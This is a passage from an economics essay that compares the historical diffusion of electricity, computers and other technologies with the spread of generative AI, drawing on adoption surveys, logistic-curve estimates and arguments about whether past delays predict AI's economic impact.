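The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k, or about 28 years, and the midpoint falls in 1918. The table compares this curve with the actual figures and with a second curve that goes through the same two points but levels off at 90% instead of 100%.

| Year | Actual share | Curve that levels off at 100% | Curve that levels off at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
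| 1889 | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |
| 1899 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% | 20% |
| 1919 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% | 84% | 79% |
| 1939 | 86% | 96% | 88% |

Both curves match the 1899 and 1919 figures exactly, but that is not evidence that adoption was logistic, because some logistic curve will fit any two rising points between zero and the ceiling. No one in 1919 could have used those two points to choose between the ceilings. The curve with the lower ceiling fits the later data better.

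Forecasts from earlier data would have been much worse. Someone who fitted the curve to data from 1889 and 1899 would have predicted that motors would supply 48% of factory power by 1909 and 95% by 1919, about twice the actual shares. Electric motors in American manufacturing totaled just 16,000 horsepower in 1889, so their share could grow very quickly for a decade without that pace lasting.

The curve also leaves out the redesign of factories, which mattered most for productivity. A big motor turning an old shaft counts the same as small motors with equal total power in a redesigned plant. Electricity's share had passed one half by 1919, but most of the productivity gain was still to come.

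### Computers and the Solow paradox

When Robert Solow made his remark about computers and the productivity statistics in 1987, businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet American productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. David (1990) explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that this was awkward for economists who treated total factor productivity as a measure of technical progress, because that measure had almost stopped growing just as important inventions were appearing in microelectronics, fibre optics and biotechnology.

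David answered that electricity's gains had also been slow to appear. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. If computers were at a similar stage, their gains could still come.

The productivity gains from computers did arrive, for a while. American output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year, and from 1995 to 2004 it grew by about 3% a year. Economists attribute much of the improvement to making computers and using them in industries such as retail and wholesale trade. Then growth fell back to roughly its old rate, although computers kept getting better and smartphones were about to appear. David and Wright, writing in the middle of the boom, saw signs of faster growth to come, and they were right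 about the next few years. But the comparison with electricity was more useful for predicting a boom than for predicting how long it would last. By their account, the high growth that began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s, while the computer boom ended after about nine years.

The paradox may also have come from expecting too much. Crafts took the method he had used to measure steam's contribution to growth and applied it to electricity and computers. He found that computers had added more to growth, and sooner, than either of the older technologies had at a similar stage. On his account, the contribution of computers was large by historical standards even before 1995, and the puzzle was why economists had expected more. This is some evidence that the economy had become quicker at using a new general-purpose technology, though computers may simply have improved much faster than steam engines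 did.

Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau compared electricity and computing in 2005, dating the electrical era from 1894 to 1930 and the computer era from 1971. Computing improved faster, prompted more inventions and fell in price much more quickly, but electricity spread more widely and evenly across industries. A rapid fall in price evidently did not guarantee that every industry would soon find a use for computers.

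### When technologies reached other countries

Electricity and computing are only two cases, and people tend to choose them because their histories are striking, so economists have assembled much larger datasets. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

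That figure is less direct than it sounds, because for most countries nobody recorded when a technology was first used. The researchers had to work out the date from the way its use grew afterwards. Leaving out adjustments for national income, their equation is roughly

ln(use) = level + trend × t + c × ln(t − T)

where T is the year in which the technology arrived. The last term makes use grow very fast at first and then slow down. Ten years after arrival it adds c/10 to the annual growth rate, and after fifty years only c/50. If use is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The adoption lag is the time from the invention to T.

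In the 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn use this method to date the arrival of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after a 1788 steamboat patent. The date for Japan is doubtful because the Second World War destroyed most of the country's merchant fleet and the equation fits Japan's figures badly. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of all their estimates, for ships and other technologies, because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

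The average lag in the draft is 47 years, but some very long delays pull it up, and the median is 35. Most of the variation is between technologies. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They also estimated intensity of use, which outside the West averaged 47% of the Western level. In their data, poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get a technology but falling further behind in how much they use it. If these differences cause the differences in productivity, as the model assumes, they account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries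 since 1820.

A telephone in the capital's main post office counts as the technology's arrival in a country, but it does little for people elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that a technology's spread does not follow the logistic curve when measured by how much people use it. The share of people who have adopted a technology cannot exceed 100%, but people can go on making more calls or using more electricity long after everyone has a connection.

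The average of 40-odd years mostly describes how long poorer countries waited for inventions from elsewhere, because Western countries account for only 22% of the country-technology pairs in Comin and Mestieri's data. That limits its use for predicting AI's progress in rich countries. The average also measures only the time until a technology arrived. Factories that bought electric motors in the 1890s had adopted electricity by this standard, though the productivity gains were still decades away.

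### Jobs and places within one country

New technologies also spread slowly inside the United States. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues searched patents, job advertisements and companies' conference calls with investors for phrases that refer to new technologies. They found that 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact came from two places, Silicon Valley and the urban corridor in the Northeast. As a technology matured, employers elsewhere began to advertise jobs that involved it, but these jobs took around 50 years to spread fully across the country.

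The 50-year figure is an extrapolation. *How Do Tech Innovations Really Spread?*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that the unevenness in how the jobs were distributed among 917 urban areas fell by 18.5% in the first ten years. If it kept falling by the same amount each decade, it would reach zero after 54 years. If it fell by the same percentage each decade, more than a third of it would remain after 50 years and it would never reach zero. The evidence that the jobs spread slowly at first is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular end date.

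Employers at first want highly skilled people for these jobs, but the share of advertisements that ask for a college education falls by almost one percentage point a year, according to VoxEU's *How disruptive technologies diffuse*, which describes an earlier draft of the research. Jobs for less skilled workers spread almost evenly across the country within 20 years, while skilled jobs stay much longer near the places that developed the technology. A technology could therefore be in ordinary use almost everywhere while the people who know how to adapt it to new purposes still live in a few cities. That would slow the kind of redesign that made electricity valuable to factories.

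### Has diffusion sped up?

Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. They acknowledge that it can't continue forever. At that rate, a 90-year lag for a technology invented in 1800 would shrink to zero for one invented in about 2010.

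*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) has the most recent data, covering 31 technologies in 139 countries. The table shows some of its average lags, with the year of invention in brackets.

| Field | Older | Later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaking | 66 years (1855) | 48 years (1907) | 14 years (1950) |
| Communication | Telegraph, 51 years (1835) | Telephone, 51 years (1876) | Mobile phone, 14 years (1973) |
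| Passenger transport | Railway, 78 years (1825) | Car, 39 years (1885) | Aircraft, 28 years (1903) |
| Electric power | Electricity, 49 years (1882) | Solar, 56 years (1954) | Wind, 23 years (1978) |

Part of this trend is a statistical illusion. Comin and Hobijn's dataset ends in 2003, so it can include a delay of 171 years for steamships but no delay of more than 20 years for the internet, which they date from 1983. Suppose four countries adopt a technology after 5, 15, 40 and 80 years. The average lag is 35 years, but a researcher who collects the data at year 20 sees only the first two countries and calculates an average of 10.

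Diffusion between countries has almost certainly sped up, though, because the illusion can't explain the whole fall in lags. Oxygen steelmaking dates from 1950, so long delays would have had time to show up. Yet its average lag was 14 years, and even the slowest countries in the estimates took less than 30. The set of countries differs somewhat from one process to the next, but it is hard to see how that could explain a fall from 66 years to 14.

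The case for a further acceleration since 1990 is much weaker. Fink and colleagues estimate that each later year of invention shortened the lag by 0.9% for technologies invented before 1990 and by 5.7% for those invented afterwards. But the only technologies in the later group are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile phone networks. An operator that already has masts and customers can introduce the next generation far more easily than a country can build its first railway. Fink and colleagues also measured how many people lived within range of a network, not how many used it. Solar power and electric cars, with lags of 56 and 37 years, don't fit a pattern of ever faster diffusion.

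Adoption has also sped up less in rich countries than in poor ones. Across the whole dataset, when one technology was invented a century after another, its adoption lag is about 50% shorter in advanced economies and about 70% shorter in developing ones. Advanced economies were usually early adopters already, so they had less delay to lose. The speed-up in these studies mostly reflects ideas and machines crossing borders sooner. It is not direct evidence that hospitals or factories now reorganise faster than in the 1920s.

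### The choice of starting date

As with steam, the length of all these delays depends on the starting date. Devine's chronology has several reasonable ones for electricity. The table counts the years from each to 1919, when electric motors supplied just over half of the power for factory machinery and the productivity surge was beginning.

| Starting point | Year | Years until 1919 |
|---|---|---|
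| A generator drives a motor | 1873 | 46 |
| First motors in factories | 1883 | 36 |
| Westinghouse sells a practical alternating-current motor | 1892 | 27 |
| Power stations begin using steam turbines | 1900 | 19 |

How quickly computers seem to have spread also depends on the starting date. The boom of 1995 began more than 40 years after companies bought their first computers, 24 years after the first microprocessor and 14 years after IBM's PC. People can make a technology look slow or fast by choosing whether to count from the first crude version or from the first one that sold well.

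The large datasets are also inconsistent about when to start counting. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the silicon cell Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars around 1900. But they count 2G, 3G and 4G from the year each network opened to the public, after years of development. Some of the contrast between quick digital technologies and slow green ones therefore comes from the choice of dates.

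Counting from a later date shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Even from 1900, factories took almost twenty years to get half of their power from electricity. The right starting date depends on the question. The date of the laboratory invention is a sensible start for measuring how long an invention takes to change the economy, but the date when firms could buy a reliable version at a reasonable price is better for measuring how long they take to reorganise. That second date is much easier to recognise afterwards. An owner who installed a direct-current motor in 1890 could not have known that the better design would be on sale two years later.

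### Technologies that never caught on

The datasets also include only technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and Comin and Mestieri explicitly assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented in the past two centuries. That assumption is hard to believe, because most inventions never spread.

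Leaving out failed inventions makes diffusion look faster and more certain than it would have looked to an investor at the time. An invention that nobody adopts has an endless adoption lag, so including it would raise the average lag. Leaving out countries that had still not adopted a technology when the data ended has the same effect.

But the sample is also somewhat biased toward slow spread. Technologies important enough to attract historians often need expensive infrastructure, such as tracks, power lines or roads, and a study of them will miss small products that spread quickly and then disappeared. A technology that can run on equipment people already own might well spread faster than the historical average. So a delay of about 40 years reasonably describes how long the great successes of the past took to reach the average country, but it is little help in estimating how likely a new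 technology is to succeed on that scale.

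## How fast AI is spreading

Generative AI is easy to try because it runs on phones and computers that people already own. The number of people who have tried it is therefore a poor guide to how much it is changing the economy. Four measures together give a fuller picture: access (how many people and firms use AI at all), regular use (how many use it every week or every day), intensity of use (how much of their work they do with it) and reorganised work (the changes firms make to get more out of it).

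### ChatGPT's users

The weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT rose from 100 million in November 2023, a year after its launch, to 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to a list in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ChatGPT took less than four years to reach a billion users, compared with eight and a half for Facebook, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, though far more people were online when ChatGPT launched.

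ChatGPT's growth has slowed. Its weekly users more than tripled in the year to October 2025, then rose by half in the following year. OpenAI had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was still just short in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). As with factory electrification, early figures don't show where growth will level off. A logistic curve through the figures for August 2024 (200 million), July 2025 (about 700 million) and August 2026 (1 billion) has a ceiling only slightly above 1 billion, which ChatGPT passed within about two months.

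These numbers best fit the comparison with a new product. Facebook gained its billion users during years when American productivity growth was slow, so a large part of humanity can use a product without a visible rise in productivity growth.

### Adults and workers

Some of the best evidence on regular use in the United States comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The share who use generative AI for any purpose rose about ten percentage points a year, from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Early accounts of the August 2024 survey gave about 40%. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of workers used it for their jobs by May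 2026. The paper treats its figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of AI users use it weekly, but only a quarter use it daily. If 62% of adults use AI, about 15% of adults use it daily.

Other researchers get different results. The Stanford page also covers a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues in which use at work has recently fallen, while Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey both find it rising towards half of all workers. Narrower definitions also give lower figures. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that it took just under two years for 10% of Americans to be using ChatGPT every week. By then, the Real-Time Population Survey had already found that over 40% of working-age adults used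 some kind of generative AI.

### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Then it changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", so that a bakery using a chatbot to write its advertisements would clearly count. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts use at about 10% of firms on the old wording and 18% on the new one. Most of the increase between the two series comes from the change in wording.

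The old series had already misled people in the other direction. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart in which AI use at large companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Under the new wording, average AI use at companies with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

The share of firms of all sizes using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census Bureau's figures. Later in October, the Bureau changed the question again, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference so far.

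Other surveys find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use in at least one part of the business, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*. Firm size again explains part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), Census Bureau researchers weight firms by employment, which raises the share using AI in the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%.

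Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. Executives expect little more growth in access over the next three years. On balance, only 4% of firms in the Stanford lab's data expect to go from using no AI to using some. Firms in most countries forecast a fall in generative AI use, though they expect to use more of other kinds. If they are right, any large economic effect will have to come mainly from current users making more or better use of AI.

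### Countries

Anthropic has measured where people use its chatbot, Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations and calculated a usage index for each country:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

A country scores 1 on an index of Claude use if it uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In August 2025, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and South Korea 3.73, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. These figures cover only one company's product and are over a year old, so they may be a poor guide to AI use in general.

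Still, the gap fits Comin and Mestieri's findings on earlier technologies. Chatbots reached many poor countries within months of launch, so the delay in access has almost disappeared, but people there continue to use them less. People in low-use countries also use Claude for fewer kinds of tasks. Over half of its use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

### How much of the work

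The share of American workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time workers thought it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours.

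According to the blog, existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but its figures support this only weakly. Dividing assisted hours by the share of weekly users gives about 15% of a user's working time at the start and 16% at the end. Bick and colleagues also find that average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for work have been flat since late 2024. So more people are using AI at work, but the typical user spends about as long with it as before, even though the models have improved enormously. Flat hours could hide some progress, since a better model can do more in the same hour. But users would then normally report saving more time, and in the blog's figures the time saved per user stayed just under 6%, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

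Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%. Use ranges from 87% among computer scientists to 5% among people who look after animals. Of the individual tasks the researchers asked about, reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate, with 61% of the workers who do it using AI.

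They use a simple formula for what this means for the economy:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (w × a × g)

Here w is a task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive those workers become. Suppose writing reports is 2% of all work and AI makes its users 30% more productive. Output rises by 0.36% if 60% of report writers use AI, but by only 0.06% if 10% do. Wider use of existing models could therefore raise output a good deal.

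Predictions of which jobs AI could help with explain only some of the differences in use. Clerical workers use it less than their tasks would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest computer skills, while people who can organise their own work tend to use it more. Use also seems to spread from task to task. People with more experience of generative AI use it for more tasks, and those whose jobs include tasks that suit it are more likely to try it on their other tasks. The researchers think workers may need time to learn the tools at first, but can then find further uses with little effort. Both this pattern of learning and the range of occupations using AI are what one would expect of a general-purpose technology. But a popular office program might also spread this way, and its spread would stop once people had found all its uses.

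Spending is a useful check because it doesn't depend on people's memories. Mediasat reports that OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and disclosed only about 40 million customers. That is roughly four times as much per customer as OpenAI earns per paying user. The comparison is crude, because one business customer can have thousands of employees, but it shows that user counts can be a very poor guide to how much people value a company's products. The two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. The benefit to customers could be many times larger, as it was with electricity.

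### Reorganised work

In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who saw any benefit to operating profit was also flat, at 37%. Like other weak early figures, this could mean either that the gains will come later, as in a J-curve, or that AI is falling short of expectations.

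Most firms have changed little so far. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. It found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. The respondents had chosen to take a business course, so their businesses are hardly typical, which makes the 15% figure more striking.

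Appel and colleagues studied companies that connect their own software to Claude, which takes more commitment than opening a chatbot. In 77% of these uses, the company handed over whole tasks instead of working through them with the model, compared with about half of the uses on Claude's website. Price seemed to matter little. A bigger obstacle for complex work was giving the model the right information, which in many firms is scattered across old systems. These firms may have to reorganise their data before they can make other changes.

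Software offers an early sign of faster change. Narayanan expected the move to custom-made business software to take decades. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had already decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Deciding against one purchase is far from reorganising an industry, but three years ago very few companies outside the software business would have considered building the replacement themselves.

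At this layer, AI looks most like electricity when factory owners were using electric motors to turn their old drive shafts. That supports the view of AI as a general-purpose technology, although the use of agents at large companies is growing quickly enough that a forty-year wait seems unlikely there.

### Productivity and jobs

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is just under half a percentage point a year, almost exactly what the stand-alone product in the earlier example would add to growth.

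Workers' reported time savings suggest something similar. They rose by the equivalent of 0.6% of work hours in a little over a year and a half. If workers turned every saved hour into extra output, this would have added a third to two fifths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is too small to detect reliably in the national figures. Even that estimate may be too high, since people can misjudge the time they save and might spend some of it on longer breaks.

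Comparisons between industries give more encouraging results. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar margin in Europe and the United States, but it does not claim that AI caused this. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so at least part of the link could run from productivity to AI use. An Atlanta Fed working paper described by TechInformed also found gains in labour productivity. The researchers expected these gains to strengthen during 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services.

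Strong national growth during a boom in data-centre construction is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Statisticians count construction as output when it happens, whether or not the finished data centre makes anyone more productive. Five technology companies invested $412 billion in 2025, equal to 1.31% of American output, according to the same article.

Employers report few job losses. In the Census Bureau's survey, AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms, and two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey that used AI, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* found that firms in the bank's region were using AI to produce more with their existing staff. *Mind the Gap* found no clear link between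 an industry's AI use and its employment.

But the 2% may not stay typical. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more parts of the business or had invested more in changing their operations. Most firms haven't gone that far. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, employees' use of AI for their own tasks made no significant difference. The result is only a correlation, and firms already planning to shrink might have turned to AI to help them do it. Executives expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

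Several studies of which occupations are suffering rank them by how often their tasks appear in chatbot conversations. These studies could easily look for job losses in the wrong occupations, because the software that sorts the conversations usually can't tell who is typing. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that officially belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers, even though people in other jobs, such as lawyers and researchers, also edit.

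### Beside the PC and electricity

The fairest way to compare how fast technologies spread is to count from the first version that ordinary people could buy or use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that, counted this way, generative AI spread faster at work than the PC did, and that in overall use its lead over both the PC and the internet was even wider.

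Generative AI has spread somewhat faster at work than the PC did. By August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, 28% of employees used generative AI for work, whereas PCs took three years from the launch of IBM's model in 1981 to reach 25%, according to The Decoder. The difference is far larger at home. Generative AI reached half of working-age adults in about two and a half years, and Appel and colleagues write that PCs took around 20 years to reach most American homes. But PCs were expensive, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. Much of generative AI's faster spread is therefore due to the PC and the internet, which had already given almost everyone a screen and a connection.

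We can also compare AI's spread with factory electrification using k, the steepness of the logistic curve. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that each measure will eventually reach 100%.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Steepness, k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 0.50 | 9 |
| US adults using generative AI | 44.6% (August 2024) | 61.8% (May 2026) | 0.40 | 11 |
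| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) | 0.26–0.30 | 15–17 |
| US factory power from electric motors | 4.8% (1899) | 53.1% (1919) | 0.155 | 28 |

In the first two rows, AI appears to be spreading about three times as fast as electricity, but those rows count anyone who uses AI at all. The share of work hours assisted by AI is much closer to the electrical measure, which was the share of factory power that came from electric motors, not the share of factories that had one. By work hours, AI is spreading a little under twice as fast. It also got going much sooner. Electric motors took 16 years from their first use in factories to reach 5% of the power, while generative AI passed 4% of work hours within about two years of ChatGPT's launch.

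If the pace held, AI would assist half of all work hours in nine or ten years. Electric motors took about twice as long to make the same gain, and factory productivity was only beginning to surge by then. The AI estimate rests on two survey results less than two years apart, and a person who asks a chatbot one question in an hour may get very little from it. The pace also may not hold. Adoption among American adults must have been much faster at first and then slowed, because extending the current trend backwards would mean that 29% of them were already using generative AI on the day ChatGPT appeared.

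None of this shows which of the three comparisons is right, because they differ mainly in what happens later. If AI is a product, the number of hours people work with its help should stop rising once they have found its uses. If it is a general-purpose technology, it would keep spreading into new tasks for decades as firms reorganised. A change as large as the industrial revolution could also begin with slow growth.

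The share of working hours that AI assists may also miss what matters most to people who expect a change on that scale. They expect AI to replace labour, and an agent that works through the night doesn't add to the hours people work with AI's help. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, already run continuously and act without a prompt. If such systems took over much of the economy's work, that share could level off or even fall while AI's output grew rapidly.

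## Whether past delays are a guide to AI

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually reason from earlier technologies. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to have a large effect on the economy.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. Whatever delayed the earlier technologies will delay AI too.
4. Therefore AI will take decades to have a large effect.

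Robin Hanson expects AI to have big effects, but much later than enthusiasts say, as happened with the internet. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias, he recalls the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasts said that a new economy had made the old rules obsolete. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained in their book *Information Rules* how much of the new economy followed from old economic principles, and other economists pointed out that steam, electricity and PCs had needed decades of reorganisation. Hanson thinks these economists were basically right, and he doesn't think he needs to follow the technical details of AI to expect a similar delay.

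Hanson counts an effect as big if it shows up in economic growth or in the share of people who work. He disagrees with the enthusiasts about timing. He thinks AI will probably transform the economy eventually, and his own model of growth modes allowed for an economy that doubles in weeks. But the technical details matter more than he allows, because the third premise depends on them. We need to know what AI can do to tell whether it will face the obstacles that electric motors faced.

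### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for delay. They claim that AI's effects will be slow "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines the assumptions behind their essay). They argue that a different factor limits the speed of each of the four stages from invention to adaptation.

Invention is slow when too many researchers work on the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new approaches.

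At the innovation stage, a model that can do a task may still fail too often for anyone to sell it as a product. Narayanan notes in his slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Products also need a lot of ordinary software. Social media sites use machine learning to choose which posts people see, but by the essay's estimate, the rest of such a system can take around a million lines of code.

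Diffusion depends on how fast people learn and how long it takes to establish that a product is safe. Narayanan thinks slow diffusion also holds back innovation. Developers have already trained their models on the internet, so he expects further progress to require models that learn from real work. But people won't give important work to an unreliable system, and developers struggle to make it reliable without experience of that work. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. *Lab vs. Life* raises the same possibility in discussing whether researchers could develop human-level AI in isolation from the real world.

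Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because many people have to agree to change. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see how much harm the delay does.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models improve quickly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. They therefore thought it was strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found the model disappointing.

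Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) is about whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about the labour market, because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable, but he disagreed about risk. His figures count against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but they are weak evidence about the 2030s.

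### Why speeding up one stage saves so little

If the stages happen one after another, the total time is the sum of their lengths, each divided by how much it has been sped up:

T = t1/s1 + t2/s2 + t3/s3 + t4/s4

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four stages takes ten years. Making invention ten times faster would cut the total only from 40 years to 31, and even instant invention would leave 30 years for the other three stages.

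| Stages that become ten times faster | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 40 years |
| Invention | 31 years |
| Invention and innovation | 22 years |
| Invention, innovation and diffusion | 13 years |
| All four | 4 years |

Past delays are the best reason to doubt that rapid progress in the laboratory must soon transform the economy. A forecaster who expects a quick transformation has to explain what would speed up adaptation.

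However, the stages overlap. Researchers are inventing new methods while firms sell products based on older ones, and some customers are already reorganising. If each ten-year stage began two years after the one before it, all four would finish in 16 years. The formula also leaves out any effect of one stage on the length of another. If faster invention produced models so much easier to use that diffusion and adaptation took half as long, the total would be 1 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 21 years.

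The calculation also leaves out the size of the effect. A firm that reorganises in 2035 will do so around the models available then. Fast invention may therefore do little to hasten the reorganisation but still make its effect much larger.

### Networks that already exist

Electricity companies had to build power stations and string wires before a factory could use their product, while AI companies can reach anyone with an internet connection. Hanson quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity did, both for this reason and because people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that creating economic value with AI takes much more than access and plain language, and that many who have tried to do so found it hard.

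Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish deployment, when a company makes a capability available, from diffusion, when people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

They accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it has made diffusion feel much faster. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet, waited for PCs to get cheaper and practised at work or at a friend's house, so they had years to get used to it before paying for a connection. People now have to decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as they hear about it.

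The thinking models also provide some evidence that past delays may be a poor guide to AI. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. The ability was already available, but having to select it from a menu had held people back. OpenAI could remove that step for hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas no one could have rearranged every American factory in a day.

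Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they dismiss ChatGPT's early growth. They argue that the first 100 million users were mostly curious early adopters, and that the service then took a year to reach 200 million. But the number of users then quadrupled in little more than a year, so the slowdown was temporary.

Existing networks shorten the delay, but mainly for obstacles that a developer can fix within the product. A developer can't fix how an insurer divides work between its departments in this way.

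### AI that helps to install itself

Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, treats how quickly AI will spread as one of three central disputes about advanced AI, along with whether current methods can reach human-level AI and how fast AI would improve afterwards. Language models did the primary drafting, and RAND's researchers directed and checked the work, so the review is more useful as a summary of positions than as an independent judgement.

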